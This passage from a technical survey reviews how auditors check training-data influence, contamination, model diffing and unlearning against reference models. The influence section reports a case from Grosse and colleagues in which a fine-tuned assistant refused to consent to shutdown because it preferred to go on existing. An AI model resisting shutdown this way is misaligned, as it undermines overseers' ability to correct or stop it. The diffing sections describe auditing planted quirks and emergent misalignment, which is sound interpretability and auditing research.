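A generator trained on too little text can also cause a mismatch, as it did in Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. Training it on more text made the controls more realistic. Collecting more texts for the final t-test would not have fixed the generator.

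### Where each method is useful

Zarzecki and colleagues recommend LLM Dataset Inference only when the auditor has unseen controls from approximately the same distribution. For example, a benchmark's publisher could use it if they had randomly withheld some questions before release and kept them private.

They consider Post-Hoc Dataset Inference unsuitable for most benchmarks unless someone can check the quality of the synthetic texts independently. It is more promising for collections large enough to train a good generator, such as a newspaper's archive. Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the snippet length at which the text-only classifier does worst.

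CoDeC is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model. Zawalski and colleagues advise running several models of similar size and design on the same dataset, including at least one that can't have seen it, such as an older model. If all the scores are similar, the dataset probably explains them, while one unusually high score deserves investigation. A model like GPT-OSS 20B would stand out on every dataset, so the auditor should also check its score on data it can't have seen.

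ConStat suits a buyer or leaderboard operator who wants to know whether a score is inflated, and it works on closed models because it needs only their answers. It can't show whether a developer trained a model on particular questions, because a model can be trained on a benchmark without its score rising. Zarzecki and colleagues consider transparent records of the training data the most reliable evidence of that, with statistical tests as a supplement.

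## Which model's training does an influence estimate describe?

Influence estimates are meant to show what difference a text made to a model, whereas membership and contamination tests are meant to show whether the text was in the training data. Researchers use influence estimates to find mislabelled examples, trace false statements to their sources, and work out how much a data provider contributed. The intended reference is the target model retrained without the text. Nobody has that model, because a separate training run for each of millions of texts would cost far too much, so researchers use influence functions to try to predict the result from the trained model alone.

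### The formula

Training looks for the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that minimise the average loss over N examples. Leaving out one example amounts to reducing its weight from 1/N to zero. An influence function calculates how fast the best parameters change when the weight starts to fall, and assumes that they go on changing at that rate until it reaches zero. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the resulting change in the loss on a *query*, the output that the researcher wants to explain:

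```
change in query loss ≈ (1/N) · gradient(query) · H⁻¹ · gradient(example)
```

- gradient(example) is the rate at which the loss on the training example rises as each parameter increases. Without the example, the parameters tend to drift in the direction that raises this loss.
- H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average training loss. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives the distance they move.
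- gradient(query) converts that movement into a change in the query's loss.
- 1/N is the weight that the example loses.

A positive result means that the example was helping the model predict the query.

The formula can be tested on a one-parameter model fitted to the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4 by minimising the average of half the squared distance. The best fit is the mean, which is 1. Without the 4 it would be 0, so the true change is −1. The gradient for the 4 is 1 − 4 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts a change of −3/4. The formula underestimates the size of the change because the fit moves faster as the weight on the 4 decreases.

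Suppose an analyst has no access to this model and uses a *proxy model* fitted to 0, 0, 2 and 4 instead. Its mean is 1.5, and the formula gives −2.5/4, or −0.625.

| Model | Change on refitting without the 4 | Change predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Target (0, 0, 0, 4) | −1 | −0.75 |
| Proxy (0, 0, 2, 4) | −0.833 | −0.625 |

The proxy's estimate is off by 0.375, of which 0.25 comes from the approximation and 0.125 from the proxy. The analyst could check the formula by refitting the proxy, but this would reveal only the approximation error.

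More data would reduce the approximation error but not the mismatch. If each dataset contained its four numbers 1,000 times, removing one 4 would change the target's mean by −3/3,999. The formula gives −3/4,000 on the target, which is almost exact, but −2.5/4,000 on the proxy, which is still 17% too small.

### What the formula matches in a neural network

The formula assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and a 2020 study by Basu and colleagues called influence estimates for them "fragile" and "erroneous". Bae and colleagues divided the difference between the estimate and retraining into five parts:

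1. **Warm start.** Retraining normally begins from random parameters, but the formula describes a small move from the trained ones. A network can have many equally good solutions, so the two may end up in different places.
2. **Proximity.** H often has no usable inverse, so practitioners add a constant to it, called damping. This has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving. In the example above, damping of 0.25 would shrink the estimate from −0.75 to −0.6.
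3. **Non-convergence.** Developers usually stop training early, so further training changes the model even if no example is removed. Suppose the fit had stopped at 0.6. Training on without the 4 would lower it to 0, but training on with the 4 would have raised it to 1. The 4 therefore makes a difference of 1, not 0.6.
4. **Linearisation.** The formula extends a straight line from the initial rate of change.
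5. **Solver error.** Software can only approximate the calculation with H⁻¹ for a large model.

In the neural networks tested, most of the difference came from the warm start, proximity and non-convergence. Linearisation and solver error were usually at least ten times smaller. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, all five were small.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). To calculate it, a researcher starts from the trained model and adjusts the parameters to minimise

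```
change in predictions on the training data
  − (1/N) · loss on the example
  + (λ/2) · (distance moved)²
```

The first term is a Bregman divergence that penalises predictions that differ from the trained model's. With the usual loss for language models, this is the average KL(trained‖adjusted). The second term favours parameters that predict the example badly, and the third is the damping, with strength λ. An influence estimate for a neural network therefore describes the trained model after a small adjustment that makes it worse at one example and otherwise changes it as little as possible, rather than a model that never saw the example.

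The difference was large in image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and correlated the formula's predicted changes in test loss with three alternatives:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
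| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few removals, the individual retraining correlations are unreliable. The correlation of −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme cases, since the rank correlation was 0.01. But none of the ten retraining figures is above 0.51, and all five for the PBRF are above 0.8.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not the effect of retraining. The evidence supports this, although the PBRF was bound to fit better because its definition includes the assumptions that make the influence formula differ from retraining. Agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation works. The PBRF's usefulness depends on the purpose. It can identify mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues show, but a publisher who says that a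 chatbot would not know something without its articles is making a claim about retraining.

### Influence in large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters and used the PBRF as the standard of accuracy. To make the computation feasible, they approximated the curvature separately for each layer. Their estimates matched the PBRF about as well as those from a much slower method.

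They did not test whether the PBRF captures the changes in training they wanted to understand. They expect it to miss some of the most interesting ones, such as the formation of complex circuits, in which many parts of a network work together.

In one example from Grosse and colleagues, a fine-tuned AI assistant had refused to consent to being shut down, explaining that it would prefer to go on existing and learning. There is a second mismatch here, because they calculated influence in models that had only been pretrained. The results therefore can't show what fine-tuning contributed to the refusal. In the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top 20 included a passage in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and one about a man close to death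 in a desert. The search covered only a fraction of the pretraining data, so it probably missed texts with more influence.

### Smaller models as proxies

Influence calculations on a large model take a lot of computing power even with these approximations, so researchers often run them on a smaller model trained on the same data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether data affect small and large models alike. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated closely with those of models with 760 million parameters, which took 175 times more computing power to train. For models with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less computing power than the largest, the correlation remained high on four test sets but weakened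 on the question-answering benchmarks SQuAD and TriviaQA.

A proxy's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. On two tasks, some proxies did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with the large model's as the training data changed.

These comparisons were between whole datasets, which can differ far more than two versions of a dataset that differ by one text. To study the influence of individual examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used image classifiers and the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). To calculate it, researchers train the target model on many random subsets of the data. They add up the estimated influences of the examples in each subset and correlate the totals with the models' actual losses, so a perfect method would score 1.

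On the image collection ImageNet, estimates from the largest model scored 0.21, and estimates from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller scored at least 0.19. The proxies' estimates were almost as good, but even the largest model's estimates predicted the effects of its own training data poorly. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to both the estimation methods and the randomness of training.

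Proxies had to be closer in scale to the large model when Khaddaj and colleagues used influence estimates to choose training data for a 760-million-parameter language model. The benefit began to fall once the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's computing power, although the chosen data still worked better than randomly selected data.

### When the architecture is unknown

An outsider may have the training data but not know how the developer built the model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, estimated influence with various proxies and scored the results against retrained copies of the target, an image classifier called ResNet-9:

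| Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| Wider version | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| Smaller version | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 |

The results only partly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a proxy from the right architecture family works even if its size is wrong. ResNet-18 is in the same broad family as the target but did worse than a plain convolutional network. In a test on a six-layer music model, a three-layer proxy scored 0.448, almost as high as the target's own architecture at 0.458, but a nine-layer proxy scored only 0.287. Knowing the target's architecture family may therefore not be enough to choose a good proxy.

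Training the proxy to imitate the target's outputs barely helped. The outputs became more similar, but the formula depends on gradients, and two models with similar outputs can have different gradients on the same text.

In another experiment, influence estimates computed from GPT-2 were slightly better before the model was fine-tuned on the texts in question than afterwards (0.182 against 0.161). This suggests that the estimates mostly reflect which texts resemble each other, since the original model could not contain any trace of the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the LDS compares estimates with many retrained models. The LDS can therefore show that estimates suit a training recipe, but not that they describe one particular model.

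### Cheaper methods as proxies

Some researchers replace the gradient calculation with a measure of text similarity that takes less compute. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. They advise choosing a substitute that uses the same kind of information as the method it replaces.

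They also report that gradient methods with and without the Hessian largely agreed on which of two texts was more influential, although their full rankings were almost uncorrelated on average. The pairwise test can overstate agreement because it fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query, so a method that exactly reverses another's ranking still gets a perfect score. Most likely, the methods agreed on some queries and reversed each other's rankings on others. Schoenegger and Roth had no retrained models with which to check which ranking was right.

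### Choosing data with small training runs

Developers also use proxies to choose between *data recipes*, which are different ways of filtering and mixing training text. They train a small model on each recipe and recommend the recipe that gives the best result. This method needs no influence formula, so the main risk is that the recipes rank differently on small models than on the large one.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the usual comparison of data recipes has the wrong reference. Data teams train every proxy model with identical settings to keep the comparison fair, but the team that builds the full model then tunes the settings for the chosen data. The intended reference is therefore a large model tuned separately for each data recipe.

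Small changes in settings can reverse the result. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on a popular web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original won at one common learning rate (the size of each training step), and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for a single step at learning rate η:

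```
change in validation loss ≈ −η · alignment + (η²/2) · curvature
```

Alignment measures how much the training gradient points in a direction that also lowers the validation loss, and curvature measures how sharply that loss bends in the same direction. Suppose recipe A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 6, and recipe B has 0.9 and 2. At a step size of η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more than B, by 0.0097 compared with 0.0089. At η = 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.08 compared with 0.07.

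Their remedy is to train proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where curvature hardly matters. They tested it on 23 recipes, tuning target models of up to a billion parameters for each recipe. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between three kinds of proxy and the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large was below 0.75. With very low rates, it exceeded 0.92 for all three.

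This is strong evidence for ordinary pretraining at that scale. Wang and colleagues proved that the method preserves rankings only for a simplified type of model, and their experiments used each training text once. At very low learning rates, the ranking mainly reflects how closely a recipe resembles the validation text, so a poorly chosen validation set could mislead a data team.

### Subtracting the base model's scores

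A fine-tuned model starts with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, which can distort estimates of what fine-tuning taught it. If a model wrongly writes "China" in a summary of a story about England, texts about England may get high scores simply because they resemble the story. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, propose calculating the same scores on the base model and subtracting them:

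```
corrected score = average score over fine-tuning checkpoints − score under the base model
```

They tested this by planting errors in a collection of news summaries. For example, they replaced "England" with "China" in half of the summaries that mentioned England. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the altered data and checked whether the texts with the highest influence scores were the altered ones. Their full method, which also subtracts the scores for correct outputs from those for incorrect ones, reached an AUROC of 0.935. Without the base-model correction, the AUROC fell to 0.679, below the 0.784 achieved by keyword search.

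This result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the original GPT-2 gave useful estimates of its own, but the two experiments had different aims. General similarity between texts helps predict how a training set affects the overall loss, but it makes it harder to find the source of one planted error. Subtracting the base model's scores could therefore make estimates worse for some purposes. The corrected score is also still not a prediction of what retraining would do. Wu and colleagues left out the Hessian, and they tested whether the method found the planted examples, not what removing them would do.

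### Do influential examples have the relevant property?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to check the results of influence functions. They trained one model on all the training data and another on the same data without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model handled the pattern or fact correctly, they tested whether influence functions traced this ability to the removed sentences.

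For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. These are the highest shares of relevant sentences that any of three influence methods put in its top ten:

| Property | Relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
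| Word order in questions; words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

To get these results, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. Researchers often don't have such a pair, and ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough for "himself" and the negation words. Keyword search with the same pairs found relevant sentences for "himself" 100% of the time, presumably because it could match the word.

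Many of the other top-ten sentences were still related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, lacks a reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn to connect "boy" with "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some high scores also came from the method itself. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled every gradient to the same length, which they think gave too much weight to single names in very short sentences.

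The low scores for facts are harder to interpret as failures of influence functions. Removing every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, and some that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. The models must have learned or guessed many facts in other ways, so the removed sentences were an incomplete list of the texts that influence functions should have found. Sindlinger and colleagues considered only facts that the model lost, but even these could depend partly on other texts. They also trained each model only once, so chance could have affected which facts it lost.

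### Removing one text or many

Leave-one-out retraining is an uncertain target. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that its results vary with the randomness of training, and that it can miss effects that depend on a group of texts. For example, if 100 articles report the same fact, removing any one might change nothing, even though removing all 100 would prevent the model from learning it. Each article's true leave-one-out influence would then be zero, and so would the sum of all 100 influences.

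This weakens both the sceptics' case and the defenders'. An influence ranking may be useful even if it agrees poorly with leave-one-out retraining, because a ranking that agreed perfectly could still miss the source of a widely reported fact. Agreement with the PBRF doesn't show that a ranking would find that source either. Bae and colleagues also found that the approximation's linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the training data.

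The most direct defence is to remove the highest-ranked texts together and retrain the model. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Dai and colleagues that did this for 15 grammatical patterns. Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself, and accuracy fell further than when they removed an equal number of random sentences. The ranking therefore identified indirect evidence that a search for the pattern would have missed. Their models were small, with at most about 100 million tokens of training text, so repeated retraining was practical. For a large commercial model, researchers can use a ranking to choose which texts to investigate, but without retraining they can't establish how much any of them contributed.

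## Does comparison with a base or retrained model isolate what training changed?

Influence estimates are predictions of how a model that nobody has trained would behave. In two other kinds of study, researchers compare a model with a second one that has actually been trained. *Model diffing* compares a fine-tuned model with its base to find what fine-tuning added. Studies of *unlearning*, which means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model, compare the result with a model retrained without that data. Even with the right second model, the researchers' conclusions depend on which features, texts or scores they compare.

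### One dictionary for two models

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to explain the activations of two models with a single dictionary of features, such as "the user has asked for something harmful". Each feature has one strength for a given text, which both models share, and a separate direction for each model:

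```
base activations ≈ sum over features of strength · base direction
chat activations ≈ sum over features of strength · chat direction
```

If a feature's base direction has length zero, the crosscoder doesn't use that feature to explain the base model. Researchers have interpreted such "chat-only" features as concepts that chat training introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that concepts that look new after training are often shared with the base model. To keep the number of active features small, the original crosscoder is trained with a penalty equal to each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways.

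In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak base direction, so a concept that both models have looks chat-only. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.4 units to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length. The crosscoder minimises the squared error plus the penalty by shortening each direction by 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the chat model and nothing for the base.

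In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features for each model. A single feature of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each of length 1, have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in which both features had the same direction.

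Their check, *latent scaling*, takes the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only feature, finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, and divides that by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The check detects shrinkage when run on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when run on the reconstructed part. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder classed as chat-only failed the check.

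Minder and colleagues recommend a crosscoder that instead uses BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and doesn't penalize length. Shortening a weak base direction then has no benefit, and splitting a concept in two takes two of the limited places. To test this crosscoder, they added features' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They split the 3,176 features ranked most chat-specific in the new crosscoder into two halves by rank. Near the start of an answer, the higher-ranked half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower-ranked half by 6%. With the original crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half.

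This is good evidence that the new ranking is meaningful, but the dictionary is incomplete, since all the features together reduced the divergence over whole answers by only 59%. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether a chat-only feature is a new concept or an old one that now appears in different contexts.

### Comparing average activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler method that needs no dictionary, called the *activation difference lens*. It subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averages the differences. The researchers then translate the average difference into words. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generates text, which is called *steering*, and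 look at what the model writes about.

They tried this on 33 *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a quirk, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. The web texts were unrelated to the quirks, but the average difference often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the two models.

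The method works because narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant bias in the model's activations. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely everywhere. When the researchers replaced this part of the activations with the base model's, the loss on the fine-tuning documents rose. The loss on ordinary web text fell in two of the three models tested.

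When unrelated web text is mixed into the fine-tuning data, a constant bias toward cake-related words raises the training loss, because those words are wrong for most of the added documents. The model must therefore learn when to use what it has learned about cakes. If the resulting change appears in only one web text in a thousand, averaging over web texts makes it a thousand times smaller. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially, and at a one-to-one ratio, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, which partly explains its weaker traces.

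The researchers also tried a mismatched reference. They compared the fine-tuned models with the base models from before chat training, instead of the chat models that fine-tuning had started from, so the difference included the effects of both chat training and fine-tuning. The agent did about as well as before in tests on two models with five sets of false facts each.

This robustness probably depends on the strength of the bias from narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces in the same study, and its effects could easily obscure a subtle later change. Researchers studying one stage of training should therefore use the checkpoint from immediately before that stage as the reference.

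### Comparing output probabilities

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' *logits*, the raw scores that determine token probabilities. At each position in a set of web texts, they list the tokens whose logits rose most in fine-tuning, then find the tokens that appear most often in these lists. At any one position, a token's logit difference equals its log-ratio score plus a constant shared by all tokens, so both measures rank the tokens in the same order.

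Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every tested ratio of web texts to fine-tuning documents, up to two to one. One likely reason is that it can detect changes in the probability of very improbable words. If the probability of "cake" rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, its log-probability rises by 2.3 nats, although the model will still almost never write it. On models with deliberately planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases. Diff Mining needs two models with the same tokenizer, and its results still depend on the choice of texts. Some behaviours that depended on the language of the query appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text.

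Comparing only what the models write can miss even more. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female with the original, using both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. Neither of their two methods detected the assumption, because the answers never stated it. The methods instead showed that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. These differences were side effects of the fine-tuning, but a developer could mistake them for the main thing the model had learned.

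### Narrow changes and unrelated models

Standard crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, even though average activation differences reveal it easily. The affected features are rare and contribute little to the activations, so most of the crosscoder's limited features go to concepts that both models use often. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) also trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations, using only features outside a reserved shared group. On ten model organisms, this method found features that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when used for steering. It performed about as well as the activation difference lens.

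Comparing models from different developers can show how they differ, but it can't isolate the effect of one stage of training because the models have no common starting point. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the crosscoder's dictionary of features into those reserved for each model and those shared by both. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and for American exceptionalism in Llama. In another pair, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

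In this design, a feature is exclusive because the researchers forced its direction in the other model to zero, so the label alone does not show that the other model lacks the concept. In simulated data with known concepts, the divided dictionary found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore also trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, transferred each feature through it, and checked whether steering with the feature had the same effect in both models. They consider the extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit because missing a dangerous feature is worse.

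### Traits the base model already had

Suppose a base model and the chat model trained from it both agree with a user's false claims 30% of the time. If the two models also give the same probabilities to the same answers, the log-ratio score of every flattering answer is zero. If the representation of flattery hasn't changed either, the average activation difference doesn't include it, and flattery would be a shared feature in a perfect crosscoder. The comparison correctly shows that chat training didn't change this trait, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the chat model doesn't flatter users.

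A published base model may already have the behaviour that chat training is supposed to introduce. If the developer included chat transcripts in pretraining, both the base and chat models will have learned from them. An auditor can instead test the chat model directly or compare it with a model that lacks the behaviour. For example, comparing Qwen with Llama might reveal a political bias that Qwen learned in pretraining, which comparing Qwen's base and chat models would miss. But if Llama had the same bias, both comparisons would miss it.

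A base model can also have a trait without showing it. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as risky financial advice, can make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Kassem and colleagues cite evidence that directions controlling this behaviour exist in the base model too, but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. So they also steer the base model with the features they find. If it then shows the behaviour, fine-tuning probably strengthened an existing tendency rather than creating a new one.

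### Forget quality and the choice of answers

In unlearning, researchers call the data they want to remove the *forget set* and the rest the *retain set*. The intended reference is a model trained on the retain set alone. Because few can afford to repeat pretraining, experiments usually remove data that the model learned in fine-tuning. Their retrained reference therefore still has what the model learned in pretraining, which may include information about the forget set.

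The TOFU benchmark tests models with questions about invented authors. For each question, it calculates a *truth ratio*, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, adjusted for length. A statistical test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. *Forget quality* is the base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value. Zero is the best score and means the test found no difference, while −2 means a p-value of 0.01.

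Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the TOFU dataset, then tried to make it forget 1% of the data, or 40 questions. They used *gradient ascent*, which makes the answers to those questions less likely. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still gave some of those answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the test with the original ones, forget quality fell to −31.05. An exact test on two sets of 40 values can't go below about −22.7, so this figure is better read as a sign of a very large difference than as the log of an exact p-value.

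Both calculations used the same retrained model, so the discrepancy came from the answers. However, new paraphrases can be a stricter test than the original wording. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small open models invented facts and then tried to remove them. Models that closely matched a retrained model on the training wordings still had a loss on new paraphrases that was 2.82 nats lower than for facts never learned. Testers should therefore compare the models on both the training wordings and new paraphrases.

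Cho and colleagues propose avoiding fixed answers altogether. They sample answers from the unlearned and retrained models and add the KL divergences in both directions. The retrained models turn out to make plausible guesses about facts they never saw. These are the surprises, in nats, of three guesses about the profession of one invented author's father, under three retrained models and two unlearned ones:

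| Guess | Retrained models | Unlearned with DPO | Unlearned with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional videographer | 1.2, 2.8, 6.4 | 14.4 | 1,856 |
| Respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9, 0.9, 1.7 | 20.6 | 2,112 |
| Accountant | 4.1, 4.2, 6.8 | 13.8 | 1,608 |

The model unlearned with gradient ascent repeated the word "narratives". The DPO model sometimes declined to answer and sometimes still gave the correct answer, "civil engineer". Neither behaved like a model that had never learned the answer. All five unlearning methods produced models that differed more from a retrained model than retrained models with different random seeds differed from each other.

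### A retrained model can still know the answer

Lower accuracy on the forget set does not always mean better unlearning, though studies often treat it that way. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) fine-tuned image-and-text models on multiple-choice questions, then trained reference models without 100 of the questions. The reference models still answered 77% to 85% of those questions correctly, because they could infer many answers from other data.

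In one setting, the original model scored 99% on the forget set and 95% on the retain set, while the retrained model scored 81% and 96%. Khan and colleagues add the differences on the two sets, which puts the original 19 points from the retrained model. An unlearned model that scored 20% and 90% would be 67 points away. It would look more successful than the original on forget accuracy alone, but unlearning would have moved it further from the retrained model.

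The right target depends on what the researchers remove. When they remove an entire class of images, a retrained classifier cannot output that class, so its accuracy on those images is zero. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the term *deletion floor* for what the retrained reference still predicts, and recommends reporting the scores of the original, retrained and unlearned models together. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) makes the related argument that unlearning should not suppress a capability the reference model has.

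The gap between the original and retrained models must also be large enough to measure. Khan and colleagues excluded another benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, because their original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retrained model 6.2%. Within such a small range, differences between unlearning methods would be about as large as the sampling error. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines the related question of whether an evaluator can miss a deletion even when the developer has retrained the model exactly.

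### Closer in scores, farther in activations

Khan and colleagues produced 234 unlearned models in their main experiment, and 170 of them kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set. Among those 170 models, 132 had scores closer to the retrained model's than the original model did, but 159 had activations farther from the retrained model's than the original model did.

This difference had practical consequences in one test by Khan and colleagues. They trained new versions of one model with the answer options in several orders, so that it learned the content of the answers and not just their letters. Of the forgotten science questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On a second benchmark, the figures were almost equal, at 9% and 7%.

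The activation result is weaker evidence than it seems from the counts. Khan and colleagues used only one retrained model per setting and trained it with the same random seed as the original, which may have kept the two models unusually similar. Among the 170 models, those with lower accuracy on the forget set tended to be farther away in activations, but Khan and colleagues caution that this may reflect the size of the update as well as its direction.

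Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, reduced the dependence on one reference by training ten image classifiers without the forgotten class. They measured how similar each model's internal representations were to those of the ten, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Similarity to retrained models on that class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 |
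| Another retrained model | 0% | 0.800 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0% | 0.603 |
| Unlearned with POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 |

All four methods succeeded when judged by accuracy. But the models they produced were all less similar to the retrained models than an extra retrained model was, though those from SSD and POUR-D were slightly more similar than the original model. The extra retrained model's score shows that even perfect unlearning would score about 0.80 on similarity, not 1.

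Text models vary between training runs too. When Yang and Yeung retrained their references, the change in loss on individual facts differed between runs by up to 0.93 nats in 90% of cases. Distances smaller than this can't distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one. They had also set fixed limits for successful unlearning, but the retrained reference met all of them in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. Anyone who sets such a limit should first check that a retrained model can meet it.

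A commercial chatbot may have no retrained model to compare with. *Position* accepts the best available substitute if researchers state what it is. Yang and Yeung use the base model from before it learned the facts, and add a set of similar invented facts that no model learned. For each set, they subtract the base model's loss from the unlearned model's. If the difference is significantly lower for the facts the model was meant to forget than for the facts no model learned, the model has probably kept some knowledge of them. In a separate test, the method rejected the original model in all 45 combinations and accepted the retrained model in 44. But it assumes that the base model never knew the facts, and a model can pass without having forgotten anything. In 12 of the 45 combinations, lowering the logits of the answers to be forgotten was enough for a model to pass all of Yang and Yeung's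 tests that only query the model.

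## How can an auditor tell that the reference is at fault?

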